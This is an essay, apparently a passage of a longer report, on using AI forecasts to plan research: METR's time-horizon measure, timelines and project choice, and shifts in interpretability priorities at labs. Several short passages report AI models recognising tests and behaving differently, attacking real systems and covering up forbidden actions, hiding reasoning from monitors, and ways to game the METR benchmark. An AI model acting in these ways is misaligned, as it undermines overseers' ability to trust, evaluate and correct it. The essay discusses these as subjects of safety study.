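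This kind of forecast gives a researcher a problem to work on, which a single rate of algorithmic progress does not. It identifies the resource that will become scarce and a rough date, which implies which skills will become more valuable. It resembles a red cell in the semiconductor roadmap. Villalobos and colleagues also listed possible ways around the limit: AI-generated text, other kinds of data such as images and video, private data, and methods that learn more from each token.

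Developers now generate training text with AI, train repeatedly on the text they have, and buy new material. Ho reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. It's hard to say how much of this was caused by forecasts of a data shortage. Developers could see their own datasets running short, and reinforcement learning turned out to be worth paying for whether or not text was scarce.

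The date is still uncertain. Extending the 2.4-fold trend from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 gives 58 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek reports a little over 32 trillion for its models of that year. Most companies with larger models don't publish this figure, so demand for data at the frontier may have matched or exceeded the trend.

The forecasts were weakest on how to choose among ways around the limit. They didn't estimate how much a year of work on AI-generated text would add compared with a year on video or on more efficient learning. In September 2026, Patel and Han still listed the marginal value of new high-quality data as an open question, along with whether it is better to expand a small collection of good text with AI or to train on it several times.

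## METR's time horizon and what it says about future work

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It comes closer to measuring how much useful work a model can do than estimates of algorithmic progress, which measure how much compute developers need to reach a given score. METR evaluates models mainly to judge their risks, but AI developers and safety researchers both use the trend in time horizons to plan.

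METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In its announcement of the same title, METR noted that the best models beat experts on most exam-style problems but couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Task length was one way to describe this difference.

### How METR gets from timed tasks to a trend

METR starts with a set of tasks, about 170 in the 2025 paper and about 230 in Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026. The tasks take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. No task requires knowing a project's history, and a program can check each result.

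METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. Each model attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

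For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In an analysis of its method from March 2026, METR gives a formula equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2.

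The 2025 paper found that models' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, a 23% chance for an 8-hour task and a 20% chance for a 10-hour task.

These probabilities are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks fell into which group could delegate far better than one who knew only the horizon.

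The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. For models from 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

### The faster trend and the tasks that need judgment

METR noted in 2025 that time horizon growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this at the time. Time Horizon 1.1 made the faster pace clearer. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer increase it so quickly.

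Growth in the time horizon had not slowed by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. A one-hour horizon has to double 7.4 times to reach 167 hours, a month of human work. This takes 4.3 years at the 2025 rate and 2.2 years at the 2026 rate.

Kinniment and colleagues also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models did worse where the work required judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models have improved at designing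 evaluations, and METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. The horizon has therefore grown fastest on work that is easy to check, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on other work to remain hard to establish. A laboratory can use the trend to plan how much coding to hand to AI, but it has much less evidence for judging whether AI will soon be able to set its research agenda.

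### What a horizon leaves out

One of the 2025 paper's main authors later listed its limits in a note for METR. The best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, so a planner shouldn't care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

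Horizons also differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived images poorly. If horizons for both kinds of work double every seven months, computer use lags by three to four years. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at only about two minutes. The length of a task also doesn't always predict its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

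METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. An employee usually knows the project's history, works with other people and produces something that no program can grade. In the 2025 paper, models did worse on "messier" tasks, and METR later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests. Developers can also train models on any task that a program can grade. A METR author therefore thinks it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance in real work.

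OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). These separate rates are more useful than an average to a laboratory deciding which work to automate first.

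In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for its own work, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

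Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from a METR measurement, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. This could matter a great deal for an 80% horizon, because if nobody can do a fifth of the tasks, no model can exceed 80% on average, even if it does all the others perfectly. But the slower growth would be a serious problem for anyone who plans from METR's trend. A fixed gap between tests and real work would only delay the forecast, but a gap that widens over time would make its growth rate wrong too.

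Turning a time horizon into a research speed-up requires still more information, such as how long it takes to instruct the AI and check its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher an hour, an AI succeeds at it half the time, and the researcher needs 15 minutes to give instructions and check the result. If the AI fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. The average time is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, a 1.33-fold speed-up. If instructing and checking take 30 minutes, the average is 60 minutes and the AI saves no time. Raising the success rate to 80% would give a 2.2-fold speed-up in the first case and 1.4-fold in the second.

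The horizon helps estimate only one of these numbers, the success rate. METR's author says researchers would also have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves, using sources such as screen recordings. Longer horizons can also make each failure harder to deal with, because an AI that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and METR can't measure horizons for such high rates. For 99%, it would need about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

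### Arguments about the task sample

METR's plot became so well known that people treated it as a measure of general AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, calling the plot "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." Transformer objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR largely concedes. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes the hope that the measure would be an "omnibenchmark", able to compare any model on any task in units of human time. METR's own results for different kinds of work show that a single horizon can't do that.

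*How to game the METR plot* objects to choosing research priorities from a plot with only 14 tasks in the important range of one to four hours. Six of those tasks were between two and four hours long, and most of the six were cybersecurity contests. Because METR had published descriptions of the tasks, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, even if the model improved at little else.

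In its March 2026 analysis, METR tested whether the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the 1.1 tasks, distorted the results. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of this drop of almost five hours came from four machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded no more than half the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

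*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points out that METR estimates task length using only the times of people who persist and succeed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and that counting failures would make its estimates longer, so leaving them out lowers the models' horizons.

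*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the objection. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. If horizons double every seven months, a 2.3-fold error changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight months. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. Most of the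 longest tasks also have estimated lengths instead of measured ones, so METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### What happens when models outgrow the tasks

Most benchmarks become saturated, or unable to separate the best models, only when those models pass nearly every task. METR's time horizon has this problem earlier, because estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks that the model fails.

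In March 2026 METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of this interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than two years of progress at a rate of one doubling every seven months. The measurement therefore couldn't show whether the model was on the old trend or well ahead of it. But the estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier, and according to the newsletter Understanding AI, this did much to create an impression of accelerating progress.

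With so few hard tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on choices that the analyst has to make. METR tried several alternatives:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leaving out public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Using other reasonable success curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
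| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Leading models fall by about 30%, but possibly by anything from 0 to 60% |

Strangely, the change in the first row improves the model's record but shortens its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently everywhere, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than 2 hours.

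METR also found a mistake in its fitting method. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier language models. Forecasters rely on the newest measurements to tell whether growth has sped up, so a saturated benchmark that affects those measurements most makes this harder to judge. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

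METR could use the trend directly in planning, because it needed to know how long the tasks in its next set should be. If a new set takes nine months to build, the horizon will grow 2.4-fold in that time if it doubles every seven months, and 5.7-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR would need far longer tasks in the second case, and long tasks are the most expensive to make and to time. The decision-maker, the options and the purpose were already clear, so METR mainly lacked the growth rate.

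### A forecast overtaken in weeks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, used the trend to forecast the longest horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of that year. As Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

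Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and by 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour measurement was noisy, but Cotra also had other evidence. METR estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling about every 3.3 months, close to the pace that Kinniment and colleagues later reported.

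Cotra also doubted whether very long horizons would mean much. One person has to fix a single bug, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project can usually be divided, and a project that takes years of work nearly always should be. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Cunningham has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

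A METR author also points out that none of the 2025 tasks involved working with anyone else, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. An AI with that horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to work alone for the whole three years. A laboratory would plan very differently for these two cases.

### How much of a long forecast the trend settles

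The AI Futures Project uses the horizon trend in a model that forecasts when AI will be able to take over an AI company's coding, a stage it calls the Automated Coder. The model's "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" parameter describes how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. According to METR's author, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date from 2028 to 2050.

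A simplified calculation shows how one parameter can have such a large effect. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take 4 × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months, or 4n months if d = 1.

| Growth in the horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker (d = 0.9) | Steady doubling (d = 1) | Each doubling 10% slower (d = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
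| 8-fold (3 doublings) | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 256-fold (8 doublings) | 23 months | 32 months | 46 months |
| 32,768-fold (15 doublings) | 32 months | 60 months | 127 months |

After about a year, the three cases differ by only a month or so in either direction, which is too little for METR to detect with its wide error bars. After 15 doublings, they differ by nearly eight years. If d stays at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

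The METR author sees a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks. But forecasters can't tell from this argument when the speed-up will begin or how strong it will be. The data so far barely constrain the parameter for the speed-up, so forecasters have to choose its value mostly by judgment.

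Evidence about the speed of research, which METR's time horizon doesn't measure directly, can also change the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

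### Rehearsing work with 200-hour AI

In March 2026 METR tried another way to connect the trend to decisions. Kwa ran a two-hour exercise in which one manager and two researchers at METR rehearsed their own jobs with the AI they expected to have 12 to 18 months later (Kwa, 2026). They kept their current priorities but pretended to have AIs with a 50% horizon of 200 hours and an 80% horizon of 40 hours. They also pretended that everyone outside METR still had the AI of February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

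The expected date depended on the faster trend. Going from 12 hours to 200 hours takes about four doublings, or 15 months at 3.6 months each. At the old doubling time of seven months, it would take more than two years.

Each turn covered half a working day. The players held a five-minute meeting, then had ten minutes to fill in a spreadsheet with what they and their AI agents did each hour. They got through two simulated days. The agents' success followed the assumed horizon for work that a program could check, while Kwa decided how well they had done on less checkable work.

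Most people estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they did with their real AI. The horizon was 17 times longer, so a threefold speed-up would mean that speed grows as the horizon to the power 0.39 (17^0.39 is about 3), making the team about 31% faster with each doubling of the horizon. A fivefold speed-up would mean 48% per doubling. Kwa warns against giving these numbers much weight, because people may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done and other teams would get different results.

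The more useful findings were about the team's bottlenecks. Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time understanding results or, on tasks near the limit of the agents' ability, checking them. By the second day, one researcher, Nate Rush, was fully occupied with working out what his colleagues' agents had built. It became easy to try the three best ideas at once, but harder to keep track of them. Agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight if someone had planned the project so that a long, well-defined job was ready by evening.

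Kwa then sketched a future METR project on how AI agents might work together to sabotage research. The project would take about 42 days, but agents would work for only about 8 hours of that, excluding the time needed to run the tests. An AI company would need 14 days to review the findings before publication, and METR would wait 10 days for access to an unreleased model. Human contractors would spend 6 days checking a sample of the results, and METR's leaders would spend 5 days on an internal review.

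This sketch approximates the marginal value of different improvements. Making the agents twice as fast would save 4 hours out of about 1,000, or 0.4%. Halving the company's review time would save up to a week, or a sixth of the total. If the sketch is roughly right, METR would gain more from negotiating faster reviews and access than from better coding agents, even though the trend is about the agents.

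Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could ease some of these delays by predicting a reviewer's comments or a survey's results, so that the researcher could improve the draft before asking for the real ones. Cunningham also felt like a lab head who spends all day reviewing other people's work, and noted that such labs can produce superficial papers because the head has no time to check detailed arguments. Less experienced staff seemed likely to struggle to contribute, so training them could become a priority, which researchers would not learn from a horizon plot.

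Unlike the trend, the exercise had a particular team that aimed to evaluate AI models for risk, and the players had to choose what to do with their time. It took only a few people two hours each.

The game is weak evidence. The players imagined the results, and the organiser decided how well the AI had done in the kind of work where future ability is most uncertain. Two simulated days are too short to reveal problems that build up over months, such as code that nobody understands any more. Under the rules, only METR had the new AI. In reality, companies would use similar AI to release more models, which would increase METR's workload, and perhaps to review findings faster. Kwa also expects people to adapt, for example by running several projects at once while they wait.

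Other versions of the game could show which conclusions depend on the forecast. Kwa suggests one with a 50-hour horizon to guide METR's next quarter, and another about AI research and development. If slow outside reviews hold up the team at both 50 and 200 hours, METR can start speeding them up without knowing which trend is right. If a tool for managing dozens of agents helps only at 200 hours, the case for building it now depends on how soon such AI arrives and how long the tool takes to build. METR could later compare the players' guesses with records of how its staff spend their time.

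## Forecast dates for advanced AI and the planning of safety research

On its own, a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive can change priorities only by showing which safety projects could finish in time to matter, not which would work best. The chip industry's planners could start work 12 years ahead because they had agreed on a date. Safety researchers have to plan for a date that depends mostly on other people's work, and forecasters disagree about it by decades.

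### Choosing between a long project and a short one

Suppose a safety researcher can start one of two projects. One takes three years and is worth 10 if it finishes before a critical date, such as the day a company builds an AI that could take over from people if its goals were wrong. The other takes one year and is worth 4. Either is worth nothing if it finishes late. If T is the number of years until the critical date, the expected values are 10 × P(T > 3) and 4 × P(T > 1), so the three-year project is better if

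P(T > 3) / P(T > 1) > 0.4

If the first year passes safely, the chance that the next two years also pass safely has to be above 40%.

To see how a forecast affects this ratio, suppose that each year the critical date has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't already. A forecast with a median of m years then gives P(T > t) = 0.5^(t/m).

| Median forecast | Chance of having one year | Chance of having three years | Ratio | Three-year project | One-year project |
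|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 99% | 96% | 0.97 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 years | 87% | 66% | 0.76 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 71% | 35% | 0.50 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 50% | 12.5% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), cites a chart of forecasts on the website Metaculus, where within five years the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. The researcher in this example should choose the three-year project both before and after that revision. A much smaller revision, from two years to one, reverses the choice, because the projects are equally good at a median of about 18 months.

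Some forecasts are now in this range, including the one that Lifland and colleagues moved to 2027. But the median alone isn't enough to choose a project, because most forecasts also give a good chance of a much later date. If there is a 50% chance of having more than one year and a 30% chance of having more than three, the ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.6, and the three-year project is better even though the median is one year.

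Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all mental work within a year, and a 28% chance that it will by January 2029, a little under three years away at the time. With those probabilities, the three-year project is worth about 7.2 and the one-year project 3.6.

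The example leaves out what the researcher would do after finishing the short project. If two more one-year projects worth 2 each could follow it, the break-even median rises from 18 months to about four years. AI tools may lower the break-even median by shortening the work. If they halve the time each project takes, a median of one year gives the same ratio as a median of two years did before, and the longer project is better again.

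The values of 10 and 4 may also depend on the date. Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that work aimed at an early date has special advantages, because fewer people are doing it and it would help when society is least prepared. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* considers how good the future would be with an early or a late date, and counts China's greater influence as one reason to expect a less good future if the date is later.

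Planners need to know lead times as well as dates, but published records of lead times are rare. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains one. On 19 February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be as effective as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by 1 January 2027, 316 days later, and it finished on 6 October, after 229 days. One project can't show whether the company usually overestimates lead times, but a few dozen such records could.

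### Ord's reasons for early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of a year's work depends on when someone does it. Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Ord's argument for waiting is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find out that another kind was the danger, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

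Ord gives four reasons for starting some work early:

- Course setting: if a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more effort.
- Self-improvement: a researcher who trains early can use the new skills for longer.
- Growth: money can earn returns, and recruits can bring in more recruits. Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
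- Serial depth: some research has stages that have to follow one another, so adding people at the end can't replace starting early. Ord was least certain of this one, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

All of these reasons depend on how much time is left. Suppose a researcher can spend a year either on research or on finding one recruit, who then needs two years of training. If the critical date is ten years away, the recruit can do seven years of research before it. If it is three years away, the recruit does none, and the researcher has lost a year of research. A near date also weakens the case for waiting, because postponed work must still finish before it.

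In 2014 a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. Ord concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He thought it plausible that specific research might then be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while growth and course setting might be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the risk was real or attract other researchers to the subject.

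The warning about nearsightedness looks right in hindsight. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, failed to foresee large language models or direct its work towards making them safer. The advice on growth also has some support. Ord recalls that ten years ago the founder of AI governance still had to explain the field to him, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. But this is one successful case, and there is no count of the fields that people tried and failed to found.

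By 2026, Ord's median forecast for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He now worries that people working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after considering them. He also favours plans that don't depend on today's companies and politicians, because the world of 2035 may look very different.

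### A forecast written for a funder

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a draft report on when AI might become transformative. People call it "biological anchors" because it uses biology to guess how much compute it would take to train such an AI. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years, a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. A much higher anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, is an estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. Cotra weighted several anchors by judgment, then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute as prices fell, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

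The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of anchor. Even if training compute grows fivefold a year, getting from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations takes about 24 years. Cotra's median was around 2050, and she later moved it to 2040, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

A funder could use the table's assumption to work out which grants this revision affects. Measured from 2022, the median forecast moved from 28 years away to 18. The chance that a three-year project finishes in time falls from 93% to 89%, which would rarely change a decision. For a 15-year effort to build a new academic field, the chance falls from 69% to 56%, so the effort loses about a fifth of its expected value. That could change the decision if funding the field was only slightly better than the next best use of the money.

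The report dealt almost entirely with timelines, so it could help funders decide how urgently to spend and how much to put into slow projects. It couldn't show which grantees were good or which kind of safety research would work.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions and its change of course

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the company's assumptions about AI progress and what follows from each. The company is very uncertain about timelines but finds it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so it favours safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods.

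Google DeepMind's other assumptions are about what kind of progress to expect. It assumes that developers will keep using roughly today's methods, so experiments on today's models are useful. It also assumes that AI won't stop at human ability, so people will need AI's help to supervise systems more capable than they are. AI may speed up its own development, so safety researchers should use it to speed up their work too. Finally, it expects no large jumps in capabilities relative to the effort and compute put in, so researchers can test safeguards as models improve. If Google DeepMind became convinced that powerful AI was 20 years away, it would have less reason to insist on safety measures that can be added quickly, but it would still need a way to supervise superhuman systems.

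Later that year Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it, and the team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted in December 2025, the team explains that it now starts from a safety problem and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests on current models that stand in for the problem it hopes to solve later.

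Disappointing results were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that try to split a model's internal activity into separate, understandable parts. It reduced the reconstruction error but couldn't tell how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. Proxy tasks were more informative. The method was good at finding unexpected things inside a model, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods usually worked better.

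Newer models had also made new safety research possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts and used the difference to suppress this recognition. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers couldn't have studied test recognition empirically a year earlier.

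Timelines played a smaller part in the change. The team considers AGI within two to five years likely enough that it particularly values work that pays off by then. But it also thinks that frequent feedback would make research faster even if AGI were 20 years away. It says either point is enough to support some of its general approach. Nanda gives no dates in the talk on the change. In an earlier interview with Wiblin, Nanda had concluded that the most ambitious form of the research was probably dead, for technical and practical reasons.

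Short timelines can also support the opposite choice. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI comparable to a country of geniuses could arrive by 2026 or 2027. He hoped researchers could succeed at interpretability before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and treated the short time as a reason to push harder. The Google DeepMind team thought similar dates were possible and gave up on near-complete understanding. They disagreed mostly about how much the research could achieve in the time available.

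That judgment may be wrong. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one older image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary design improvements. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the claim a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, the ambitious research is worth more than the team thought, regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

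*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the new way of choosing projects. It argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods that ignore a model's insides, researchers will keep the work that wins the comparison, which may not be the work that produces understanding. A commenter on the original post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries around benefits within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but claims that the next researcher would do more good with the pragmatic approach because too many people already prefer basic science. The decision depends on this claim about marginal value, and the team admits that it is hard to tell how crowded each approach is.

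### Anthropic's move towards nearer results

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly been trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This range is the expected wait for useful results, not a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability.

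Most of Lindsey's reasons concern problems the company already has. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so people who monitor a model only by reading its reasoning may miss more. This made tools for looking inside the model more urgent. Another reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved disappointingly difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were making progress.

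In the example of the two projects, a present need like this raises the value of the short project without changing the forecast dates. If that value doubles from 4 to 8, the three-year project is the better choice only if the ratio is above 0.8, instead of 0.4. A researcher with a median of five years, which gives a ratio of 0.76, would therefore switch to the short project without revising any forecast. Capability trends still mattered here, through what models could already do. Someone who read only the 18-month figure might wrongly conclude that Anthropic expects its research to be useless after that.

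### How accurate AI forecasts have been

How much a plan relies on forecasts should depend partly on how accurate past forecasts have been. Todd's October 2026 review found that the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done well.

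Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses forecasts made about a year ahead more favourably. The table combines results from both reviews.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, survey median | 40% in 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, survey median | 60% in 2025 | 72.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming, Todd's forecast | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
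| 80% time horizon, most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, median of over 1,000 AI researchers | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest error was on the question most like a forecast of advanced AI, which asked when AI would do something it had never done before. In December 2024, the researchers expected this to take about 30 years, but it took less than two. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

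Only some developments have arrived earlier than forecast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's 2026 revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within the stated range and two were much too slow. The errors aren't independent, because several came from the same doubt about the faster pace since 2024.

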